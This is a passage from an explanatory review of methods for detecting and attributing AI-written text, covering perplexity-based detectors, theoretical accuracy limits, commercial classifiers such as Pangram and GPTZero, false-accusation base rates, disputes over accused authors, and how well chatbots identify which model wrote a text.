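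Researchers have also tried adjusting the substitute's probabilities to match the writing model's. In *kNNProxy* (2026), every such adjustment improved Fast-DetectGPT, which supports the view that the mismatch between the two models causes part of the failure. But one of the adjustments lowered Binoculars' AUROC by 11% on a mixed set of texts.

The assumption that machine text has lower perplexity than human text may be wrong for some recent models. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that the direction of the perplexity signal has become counter-intuitive. A detector that always treats low perplexity as a sign of a machine would then rank many texts in the wrong order.

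Human text can also be predictable, for example when it is famous and models have seen it many times in training. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range. Three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested scored in that range. The researchers argue that this is consistent with what the score measures, which is how likely a similar model would be to produce the text. But the score could still wrongly flag human work that is full of standard legal phrases. Code has the same problem because its fixed syntax makes many tokens predictable whoever writes them. Simple English alone caused few errors, though. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by non-native writers, with or without grammar corrections.

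Cross-perplexity only partly makes up for the missing prompt. EchoPrompt, a method by Bao, Ren and colleagues, puts a general opening in front of each text that begins "You are a helpful, versatile, and intelligent AI assistant". It then measures how much more likely the text is under an instruction-trained model given this opening than under the base model without it. The increase is larger for machine texts, because they were written in response to a request. EchoPrompt averaged an AUROC of 0.96 and caught 82% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. These results come from the older benchmarks, so it would be worth repeating Nakajima and Mizuno's test with EchoPrompt.

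Temperature also changes perplexity. Tokens drawn from the "thanks for" probabilities at temperatures 0.5, 1 and 2 have perplexities of 2.8, 3.4 and 4.0 under the original probabilities. This is a particular difficulty for Fast-DetectGPT, because text drawn at temperature 1 from the scoring model itself has an average score of exactly zero, μ being by definition the average of such draws. The average rises above zero only if the generator favours likely tokens more strongly than the scoring model does, for example because of a lower temperature or a limit on unlikely tokens. Mitchell and colleagues found that such limits made detection slightly easier.

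Diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, can produce text with human-like perplexity even at temperature zero. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compares one such model, LLaDA, with a Llama model. Llama's rephrasings of human texts had an average perplexity of 18.4, compared with 44.6 for LLaDA's and 43.0 for the human originals.

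Short texts give noisy scores because a single word can dominate the average. Replacing "late" with "purple" quadrupled the perplexity of a five-token sentence, but the same replacement would raise the perplexity of a 500-token text by about 1.4%. In the EvoBench category that Jiang and colleagues note has short texts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.56 and Binoculars had 0.54, barely better than guessing.

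### A limit on every detector

All these failures are specific to their methods, but there is also a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do, which depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Total variation distance (TV) measures this overlap as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

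Suppose that only three texts exist. People write A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model writes them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The largest difference is 0.1, so TV is 0.1. A detector that flags only C catches 30% of machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. The gap between recall and the false-positive rate is also 0.1, and no other rule gives a larger gap.

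Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this fact into a limit on AUROC. At any cut-off, recall is at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1. The best possible curve therefore starts at a recall of TV, rises in step with the false-positive rate, and stays flat once it reaches 1. The area under it is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

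If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. At a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.875. A detector that flags only 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts at a TV of 0.1, and at most 51% at a TV of 0.5.

The same inequality also means that a detector's success shows TV must be large. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained a separate classifier on each model version's rewrites. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, each classifier caught at least 97.4% of the rewrites from its own version. TV must therefore be at least about 0.96 for each version, including those from 2026. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did badly on the same rewrites because they measured the wrong thing, even though the difference was large enough to detect. The figure covers only scientific abstracts, and TV may be smaller for light edits.

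### Will better models make detection impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection must become harder, because TV will fall as models get better at imitating human text. They acknowledge that the fall in TV is an assumption and that nobody can compute TV exactly for real language, but they support their argument with two experiments. In the first, larger neural networks learned an artificial language more closely than smaller ones. In the second, they sorted tokens into five groups to make the calculation manageable, then compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. The estimated TV fell as the model grew.

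Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but reject the conclusion. Their example is a social media account with many posts. If one source wrote all the posts, and they are independent, the relevant distance is between whole collections of posts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts increases, provided that TV for a single post is above zero. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Posts that resemble one another add less information, so the examiner needs more of them.

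Longer texts help for a similar reason. TV between complete essays is at least as large as TV between their first paragraphs, because a detector can always ignore the rest. Chakraborty and colleagues tested both effects and found that giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

The two sides differ mainly in how much text they assume the examiner has. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a single sample of a given length, while Chakraborty and colleagues assume that more can be collected from the same source. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey that shares several authors with the reply, calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of texts. That criticism is fair when a platform is investigating an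 account with a thousand posts, but it does not help a teacher with one 200-word answer. A student's other essays may not help either, because pooling is only valid mathematically if all the texts have the same origin, and the student could have written some of them without a model.

The assumption that TV shrinks as models improve is also doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that DetectGPT still worked on the largest models they could test, and suggested that training on human feedback might weaken any link between a model's ability and its closeness to human text. The Llama comparisons described earlier support this suggestion, because instruction training moved the models' style away from human writing. Models have since become far more capable, and the results on abstracts show that a classifier trained on the right version can still tell its rewrites from human ones. But a developer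 could train a model specifically to imitate human writing, or one person's writing, and Sadasivan and colleagues' argument would apply much more strongly to that model.

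## Trained detectors, and what one verdict is worth

The classifiers that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on each model's rewrites did far better than Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero sell detectors that work like those classifiers but are trained on millions of documents. Both companies use neural networks. Pangram's is a transformer, the design behind language models, but its last step gives a score for each of a few labels, such as "human" and "AI", instead of a probability for every possible next token. Training software feeds the network texts with known labels and adjusts its parameters a little each time so that the correct label scores higher. This process finds features that separate human text from AI text without anyone specifying them, so the features it finds depend heavily on the training texts.

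### Matching machine texts to human ones

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) explains how Pangram built an early version of its detector. The company started with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier, so that few machine-written texts would be mislabeled as human. It then built a prompt for a language model from each human document that it used, to keep the network from learning to tell the groups apart by topic or length. For a review, the prompt gives the star rating, the name of the business and the length, and asks for a review to match. For an essay, the language model suggests a title and then writes an essay of the same length under it. Emi and Spero call the resulting texts synthetic mirrors. Pangram also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the network would otherwise learn to look for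 little else.

*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in the public collections used to train the detector. In one set of scientific papers, a human text in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation was paired with a machine text that had normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on many such pairs would learn to spot tidy formatting. GPTZero's engineers look for these accidental differences with statistical tests and by reading samples. They train on about 28.5 million documents, more than half of them news.

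### Retraining on false positives

More data stopped helping Pangram surprisingly early. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, and even a million examples in total could not push it above 98%. Emi and Spero think that most examples are so easy that the network has nothing left to learn from them after the first few thousand. They therefore went looking for hard ones:

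1. Train a first version on a random sample of human documents and their mirrors.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect the ones that it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 for each kind of writing.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these false positives, add both texts to the training data, and train again.
4. Repeat until the new version is no better than the last.

Each round trains the network on human texts it misclassified as machine-written, together with machine texts on the same subjects, so it has to learn finer differences between the two. On documents kept out of training, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%.

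Emi and Spero also tested their detector on a kind of writing missing from its training data. They removed all email from that data and ran the detector on the email archive of the energy company Enron, where it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails. After they trained it on most of the archive, it made no errors on the 1,000 emails they had held back. So even when a detector's average error rate is very low, a writer whose work is unlike anything in the training data is more likely to be wrongly flagged than that average suggests.

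### From a score to a verdict

Pangram has to turn the network's scores into a label, and it calibrates version 3.1 so that a false positive is five times less likely than a miss. In version 3.3, the score runs from 0 to 1. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) sets the bands as human up to 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately AI-assisted up to 0.75, and AI above that. A score of 0.6 does not mean that a machine wrote 60% of the text. Similarly, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the percentages in Pangram's reports are outputs of the detector, not independently established shares of AI text.

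GPTZero uses three main labels: human, AI and mixed. Adam and colleagues argue that with only two labels, a score of 50% could mean either high confidence that a machine wrote half the document or 50% confidence that a machine wrote all of it. A separate label for mixed documents distinguishes the detector's confidence from the amount of AI text. They also train the network to score each sentence. Another tool, Deep Scan, estimates how much each sentence contributed to the overall verdict. When they deleted the sentences it ranked highest, the AI score dropped, which shows that the ranking reflects what affects the score, but not that the verdict is correct.

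A long document does not fit into the network at once. Pangram 3.1 can take 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, and GPTZero cuts longer documents into windows. The detector then has to combine the windows' scores, for example by taking their average, median or maximum. Suppose five windows of an essay have AI scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.95 and 0.02. The average is 0.21, the median is 0.02 and the maximum is 0.95, so the same essay could pass or fail depending on the rule. The maximum catches a single pasted page, but it gives a long document more chances to fail. If each window independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-window human text would have an 18% chance of at least one.

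As a last step, GPTZero adjusts the three document scores to reduce false positives. Pangram replaced its method of dividing long documents two days after releasing version 3.3, and three days later it shipped a fix that changed up to 3% of predictions. A verdict therefore needs a version number and a date. According to GPTZero's *AI Detection*, researchers often leave the version out, which makes many comparisons meaningless.

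### What the companies report

Pangram 4, released in July 2026, is six times larger than the previous version. In the company's own tests, it caught 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human text, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2026). GPTZero puts the false-positive rate of its version 5.0 below 0.03%, or about 1 in 4,000.

These figures are averages over texts that each company chose. eesel, a software company that runs its own blog drafts through Pangram, notes in its *Pangram 4 review* that the 0.0041% applies to long English texts in full sentences. Pangram 4 misses 0.3% of AI text in English but 3.2% in Persian and 5.3% in Urdu, and it is not meant for texts under 50 words, code or templated writing. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of English academic texts but 0.49% of poems. They list bullet points, instructions,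 reference sections and dense equations as other likely sources of false positives.

Each company also reports that its own detector performs best. In Pangram's test of 1,976 documents from 2024, by Emi and Spero, Pangram was 99% accurate and GPTZero missed 10% of the machine texts. For GPTZero, Adam and colleagues compared later versions on texts by four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPTZero caught 99.2% of scientific abstracts and 98.3% of product reviews, while Pangram 3.1 caught 87.2% and 88.8%. Pangram flagged almost no human texts in that comparison, as expected of a detector its makers had set to avoid false positives. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that companies can pick favourable datasets and that tests on familiar kinds of text give overly optimistic results.

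### An independent comparison

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and an open-source detector, RoBERTa, trained on output from the 2019 model GPT-2. Their 1,992 human passages date from before 2020. For each passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart of similar content and length.

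To give each detector its best chance, the cut-off was set separately for each kind of text, at the point where recall exceeded the false-positive rate by the most. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of human texts the detector wrongly flagged. The second is the share of machine texts it missed from whichever of the four models it handled worst.

| Kind of text | Average words | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero |
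|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 2.4% / 5.0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 4.5% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% |

All three commercial detectors made more mistakes on short texts. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts and GPTZero up to 3.3%, while OriginalityAI gave some passages no score. RoBERTa wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts, depending on the kind of text, which shows how inaccurate a trained detector can become over time.

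The cut-offs behind the table were fitted to texts whose origin was already known, which a real user cannot do. Pangram's best cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novel excerpts, so no single setting would have given those results. With every cut-off fixed at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the machine ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3–2.9% of the machine ones. OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts.

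Different detectors score text on different scales, so Jabarian and Imas propose comparing them under a policy cap, a limit on the share of human texts wrongly flagged. A university might, for example, accept wrongly flagging at most one human essay in 200, a cap of 0.5%. The analyst sets each detector's cut-off to keep false positives within the cap, then compares how much machine text each detector misses. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only detector to meet the 0.5% cap without losing accuracy. Under a cap of 0.01%, it still missed only about 1% of the texts from most models, whereas GPTZero and OriginalityAI did poorly until the researchers loosened the cap to 1%.

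The cap is useful because the institution has to choose its tolerance for false accusations before it sees any results. But 0.01% of 1,992 passages is a fifth of a passage, so the strictest cap allowed no false positives at all. A detector that flags none of 1,992 human texts could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.15%, fifteen times the cap. To enforce a cap of 0.01%, an institution would need to test the detector on tens of thousands of human texts similar to its own.

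Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Adam and colleagues later found the reverse on texts rewritten with a mix of paraphrasing tools and nine humanizers: GPTZero caught 93.5% and Pangram 49.7%. But GPTZero had an advantage because its training data included samples from the same list of humanizers. Both results could be right for the tools and versions tested.

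### Chatbots as detectors

Desai and colleagues' comparison of Pangram with general-purpose chatbots is newer and larger. They collected documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction, and kept the 36,427 that had clear labels and an answer from every model in the main test. Each chatbot received one document at a time with a fixed prompt, no examples and no web access. The prompt asked it to list its observations, with quotations, before giving a verdict.

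Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram 4.1's recall of 97%. It wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts as AI-generated, while Pangram flagged none, but Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could easily be chance. In an evaluation published in September 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests models, had already found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

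Chatbots quickly became good at judging who wrote a piece of prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate, GPT-5.2 was 75% accurate and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%. Across 61 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of ability. These models needed no training as detectors, so further progress in general ability will probably improve detection too.

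One author, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram and co-wrote its 2024 report. But the finding that a chatbot can match Pangram hardly helps the company, particularly since GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram 4.1 costs $376 at its standard price.

Benchmarks might overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because many of the documents are public and could be in their training data. Desai and colleagues therefore tested them on 200 stories published or generated after the models' training cut-offs, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also checked whether the models were relying on dates. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a year before language models existed as proof that a text was human. But changing every year in 190 documents to "2026" altered at most four of the verdicts on prose from Opus, Sol or Gemini, no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

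Recent news articles were harder to classify. On 1,000 articles published after all the models were released, the chatbots agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time, and flagged as AI 0.5% (Gemini) to 5% of the articles that Pangram had labelled human. The flagged articles may include AI text that Pangram missed and articles by people who now write more like machines.

### How many accusations are wrong

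A false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags. An accused person wants to know the share of accusations that are wrong, which also depends on how many of the texts are machine-written. Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, through a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 90 of the machine-written essays and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 9 of the 99 flagged essays, or one in eleven, are the students' own work.

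The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. This detector is 90 times as likely to flag a machine-written essay as a human-written one. Before the test, the odds that an essay was machine-written were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 90 gives 10 to 1. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, the detector would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10 human-written ones, so an accusation would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

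| Share of texts that are machine-written | Wrong accusations at 90% recall, 1% false positives | Wrong accusations at 97% recall, 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 52% | 1.0% |

The right-hand column uses Gemini's benchmark results, and it shows few wrong accusations even where AI use is uncommon. This depends on whether 0.01% is the right false positive rate for the texts being checked. If the rate were instead 0.5%, the share of new news articles that Gemini flagged, and one text in ten were machine-written, 4.4% of accusations would be wrong.

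The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). If people wrote all the stories at that volume and the magazine screened every one, a false-positive rate of 0.0041% would produce about one false accusation every two years, while a rate of 0.5% would produce 66 a year.

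Many texts reach a detector only because a reader already finds them suspicious. Machine-written texts are more common among these than among all texts, which makes a flag more credible. But the human texts in this group are also the ones that most resemble machine prose, so the detector will probably flag a larger share of them than its average false positive rate suggests. Benchmark results don't show the net effect on a flag's credibility.

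Two detectors learn from similar texts and probably go wrong on similar writers, so running a second one adds less evidence than it would if their mistakes were independent. Only then could an analyst multiply their likelihood ratios. Detectors also often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human.

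Which detector was probably wrong depends on how common AI writing is. Suppose AI wrote one in ten newspaper articles and Pangram wrongly flagged one in 1,000 human articles. Only about five of its 500 AI labels would then be mistakes, so GPTZero would have missed most of the 108 disputed articles. In a profession that hardly used AI, the same disagreement would be much stronger evidence against Pangram.

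### The dispute over accused writers

Publishers and platforms now use these tools widely. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* lists Pangram's partnership with the newsletter platform Substack and its deals with a manuscript-scanning service and NewsGuard, which rates news outlets. In May 2026, readers accused the author of a prize-winning short story of using AI. The magazine that published the story asked Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked. The accusation did not stand, and the story later won the overall prize. In October, a critic made a similar accusation against the winner of another literary prize.

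The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, responded to the October case by explaining what accuracy figures mean for a single text. A detector can miss AI text or wrongly flag human text, and the rate of one error means little without the rate of the other. Bender objects that Pangram publishes case studies that report only one of the two. In one, the detector caught 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in another it wrongly flagged none of 25,996 student essays.

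Bender also distrusts the perfect score on the essays, because in this field perfect results usually come from a fault in the test, such as test texts that were also in the training data. The company did already know this collection of essays, since Emi and Spero had used it for their 2024 benchmark. But the perfect score could also be due to chance. If Pangram's true false positive rate were the 0.0041% that the company reports, a test of 25,996 essays would produce about one false positive on average, and none about a third of the time.

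Bender's main objection is that good benchmark results do not show that a detector's verdict on a particular text is correct. Bender notes that a case study on Pangram's website, headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", offers only Pangram's scores for the stories as evidence. This is circular if the question is whether the detector is reliable on such stories. A benchmark gives an average error rate for the texts in it, and the rate may be much higher for unusual prize-winning stories, as it is for poems. Bender places the dispute in a larger pattern of racism, in which Black authors in particular have to prove their credibility to impossible standards and software makes the suspicion look objective.

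Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, answers that detectors biased against careful, formal English by African writers would also flag such writing from before chatbots. Another blogger had used Pangram to check 150 articles published in an African magazine before 2024, and it flagged none. The share of flagged articles began to rise in 2024 and grew sharply in 2025 and 2026. Pangram's chief executive said the company had not trained on the magazine. Whitcomb also tested 80,000 words of personal writing, mostly two unpublished novels from years before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged nothing.

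These tests are good evidence against a large, permanent bias. If Pangram wrongly flagged one in ten articles of this kind, the chance of seeing none in 150 would be less than one in a million. But the tests can't rule out a rate of 1%, because all 150 articles would then still pass about one time in five. The novels are weak evidence about other people's style, as Whitcomb concedes.

Tests on old writing also don't measure how accurately a detector classifies what people write now. Some human prose has moved toward the vocabulary of language models, and Pangram's early training data contained no human text from after 2021. Part of the rise since 2024 could therefore come from human writers whose style has changed. AI use more easily explains a jump as steep as the magazine's, but the jump doesn't establish who wrote a given article. A better test would use stories and essays that people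 wrote in 2026 under supervision, without access to a chatbot. It would measure the false-positive rate on current human writing without relying on another detector to label the texts.

The most relevant check on a disputed text may be the same writer's older work. If a detector passes thirty of someone's stories from before 2022 but flags the newest, a lifelong machine-like style is no longer a likely explanation, though a recent change of style still is. Drafts and a file's editing history are more direct evidence of who or what wrote the text. Emi and Spero themselves strongly discourage using Pangram alone to judge academic misconduct.

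The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, said in May that detectors create an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts". Neil Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, does not use detectors on incoming manuscripts but thinks they could help overworked editors who check the results. He believes editors should reject suspicious submissions without accusing the writer. This spares writers a public charge, but a quiet rejection can still harm them. A ghostwriter told NPR that she lost a book proposal after detectors flagged a sample she had written herself. The client said it decided on experience and fit. The ghostwriter now avoids em dashes, which she had used for decades, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that her writing will look human.

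## Telling one model from another in prose

Readers who accept that a model wrote a text may want to know which one. A magazine might be checking whether a contributor used the one tool it allows, and a lab might suspect a rival of training on its outputs. A detector can identify the lab and model family correctly but get the exact model wrong. For example, if it attributes a Claude Opus 5.5 story to Claude Opus 5, it is right about the lab (Anthropic) and the family (Claude Opus) but not the model.

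In a closed-set problem, the detector picks the best match from a complete list of candidates, while in an open-set problem it must also be able to return "none of these". Real disputes are nearly always open-set, because labs keep releasing new models and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight one.

Many classifiers cannot report that none of the candidate models wrote a text. They compute how well the text fits each candidate and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model that is not on the list wrote the text. Candidate A gives the text a probability of 1 in 10³⁰⁰, candidate B gives it 1 in 10³⁰², and the rest give it far less. A might typically give its own texts of that length a probability of 1 in 10²⁵⁰, so it is a very poor match, but after rescaling it gets 99%.

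### Picking from a fixed list

A classifier can usually tell which of a known set of models wrote a text, if the models come from different labs. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each model, trained a neural network on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. The network identified the right model 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The researchers themselves did much worse, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. They were right only 60–70% of the time when choosing between two models, where guessing gives 50%.

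Most of the signal is in the choice of words, since shuffling the words of each reply hardly lowered the accuracy. Other features also matter, because accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the replies. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, since chatbots tend to open with certain words, such as "Certainly!". That clue is little help with a published article, whose author will have deleted the greeting. But the classifier did not depend on such surface features. In a parallel test with four open-weight models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompts asked for plain text without lists or bold type.

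The classifier was 87.3% accurate on the base versions of the four open-weight models, which had no instruction training. Llama and Qwen were the hardest pair of base models to separate, at 81.7%, but the classifier separated their instruction-trained versions 97.8% of the time. Instruction training therefore moves models away from one another in style, as well as away from human style.

Models from the same series are much more alike. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters), and it was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It could barely separate the 14 and 32 billion models, with 63.1% accuracy against 50% for guessing. The four models share most of their training data and procedures, so a classifier has fewer differences to find. Different sampling settings on a single model were also hard to tell apart.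 A classifier choosing among five temperatures was right 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

The 97.1% figure comes from an easier task than an examiner usually faces. The list of candidate models was complete, and the classifier had 10,000 samples from each. Giving every model the same prompts made the test a fair measure of style, because the classifier couldn't use the topic as a shortcut, but it also made the test replies the same kind of writing as the training replies. Real users' requests vary more, from wedding speeches to grant reports, and companies' system prompts differ too. When Sun and colleagues tested their classifiers on replies to other collections of prompts, including real users' questions, accuracy stayed between 88% and 99%. New prompts are therefore a fairly small problem for chat replies, and more recent closed-set work has similar results. *Synergizing Stylometrics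 with Semantics* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 95.6% on Wikipedia-style text from six model families.

### Newer versions and missing authors

Detectors have more trouble with new models than with new prompts. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected texts from four successive versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained detectors on the oldest version of each and tested them on the three later ones. The detectors only had to name the series, such as Claude, and not the version. The new kinds of writing in the table are patents and answers to technical questions, which the models wrote under an unfamiliar system prompt.

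| Test texts | Sun and colleagues' classifier | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, same kinds of writing | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Same versions, new kinds of writing | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions, same kinds of writing | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Newer versions, new kinds of writing | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, starts from one pretrained language model and trains a small add-on for each series to make the model better at predicting that series' text. To attribute a text, it computes the probability of every token under each add-on and picks the series whose add-on predicts the text best. It limits how much a single token can count, so one odd word cannot decide the result. Sun and colleagues' network learns whatever separates the five sources in the training data, and some of those differences disappear with the next release. ATLAS has to learn what each series' writing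 is like as a whole, which seems to change more slowly, but it still misattributed one in six texts from newer releases.

Both detectors still had a complete list of series. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, tested attribution without a complete list. They had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words, trained attribution methods on nine of the models, and tested the methods on books by the tenth. The performance of existing methods dropped by as much as 70%, even with 10 to 35 training books per model. Longer texts are usually easier to detect, but book-length text did not make up for the missing candidate. They propose a method that compares each book's fingerprint with those of known authors. The fingerprint records how predictability, as measured by a small language model, changes from one word to the next.

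An "unknown" category only works if its training texts resemble the writing of the authors who turn up later. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) trained a network to sort short political analyses into Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral and "unknown", and it had an F1 of 0.99. But the unknown texts all came from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, so the network may have learned those two styles rather than how to detect an unfamiliar one.

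Dietrich also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right model 70.4% of the time when given only the names of the four candidates, and 99.6% of the time after seeing ten labelled examples from each. If an examiner can narrow the candidates to a few, collecting fresh samples from each on a similar task will probably help more than a better detector.

### Thirty-four models and no list

Desai and colleagues tested attribution without a list or samples. They gave the same 75 prompts to 34 models that 11 labs released between September 2024 and October 2026. Twenty-five prompts asked for short stories, 25 each gave the topic and length of a real news article from October 2026, and 25 were briefs for op-eds. The models ran at their default settings and produced 2,542 texts, with median lengths of about 2,000 words for stories, 900 for news and 1,000 for op-eds.

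Five chatbots then acted as detectors. The prompt was nearly the same as in the human-or-AI test but asked for the developer, family and version. The table gives the share of texts for which each chatbot answered correctly. "Big three" means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Detector | Lab, big three | Lab, other eight | Lab, all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
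| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Fable named the wrong lab for only two of the 973 texts from the big three. Neither length nor language made much difference to Opus. It was right about 98% of the time even on texts of 500 to 1,000 words, and on op-eds in seven other languages, including Bulgarian and Japanese, it named the right lab for 98.2% of the big three's texts.

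Fable's overall accuracy of 59.9% depends on the mix of texts in the experiment, where 21 of the 34 models came from the other eight labs. In a setting where nine out of ten machine-written texts came from the big three, its accuracy would be about 93%.

Most of the other eight labs release open weights, but that doesn't in itself make their texts hard to trace. Fable and Opus attributed all 150 texts by Gemma, Google's open-weight series, to Google. Fable also named the right lab for 92% of texts by Mistral Large 3 and 93% of those by Kimi K2.5, both open-weight. Overall, it attributed about 44% of the other eight labs' texts to a lab outside the big three. When it named such a lab, it was right 79% of the time.

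Fable named the exact model for 64% of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by models from 2026. It usually named an older model from the same lab instead. The chatbots sometimes made such errors while stating high confidence. Argon claimed at least 85% confidence in its full identification for 875 of the 972 big-three texts it answered, yet it named the exact model for only about 180 texts in the whole experiment.

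### What a lab's name is worth as evidence

High recall does not make an answer reliable here, just as a detector that misses almost no AI text can still wrongly flag human writing. Fable attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, and Anthropic's models had written about half of them. Of the 776 texts it attributed to OpenAI, 39% were OpenAI's, and most of the rest came from the smaller labs.

Fable answered "Anthropic" for 99.3% of Claude's texts and for about 13% of the texts by the other 30 models, so on average the answer favours Claude with a likelihood ratio of about eight. But Fable, Opus and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The likelihood ratio between Claude and Kimi K3 is therefore at most 1.1, and the answer "Anthropic" is almost no help in telling the two apart. The same holds for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from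 the Chinese lab Zhipu. Because people can run open-weight models themselves, the answer also cannot rule out a model on the writer's own computer.

Every text in this experiment was machine-written, and the prompt asked which AI model had written it. A person's essay would presumably have been attributed to a model too. An examiner who doesn't first check whether a machine wrote the text could therefore get a confident-looking attribution to a model for something a person wrote.

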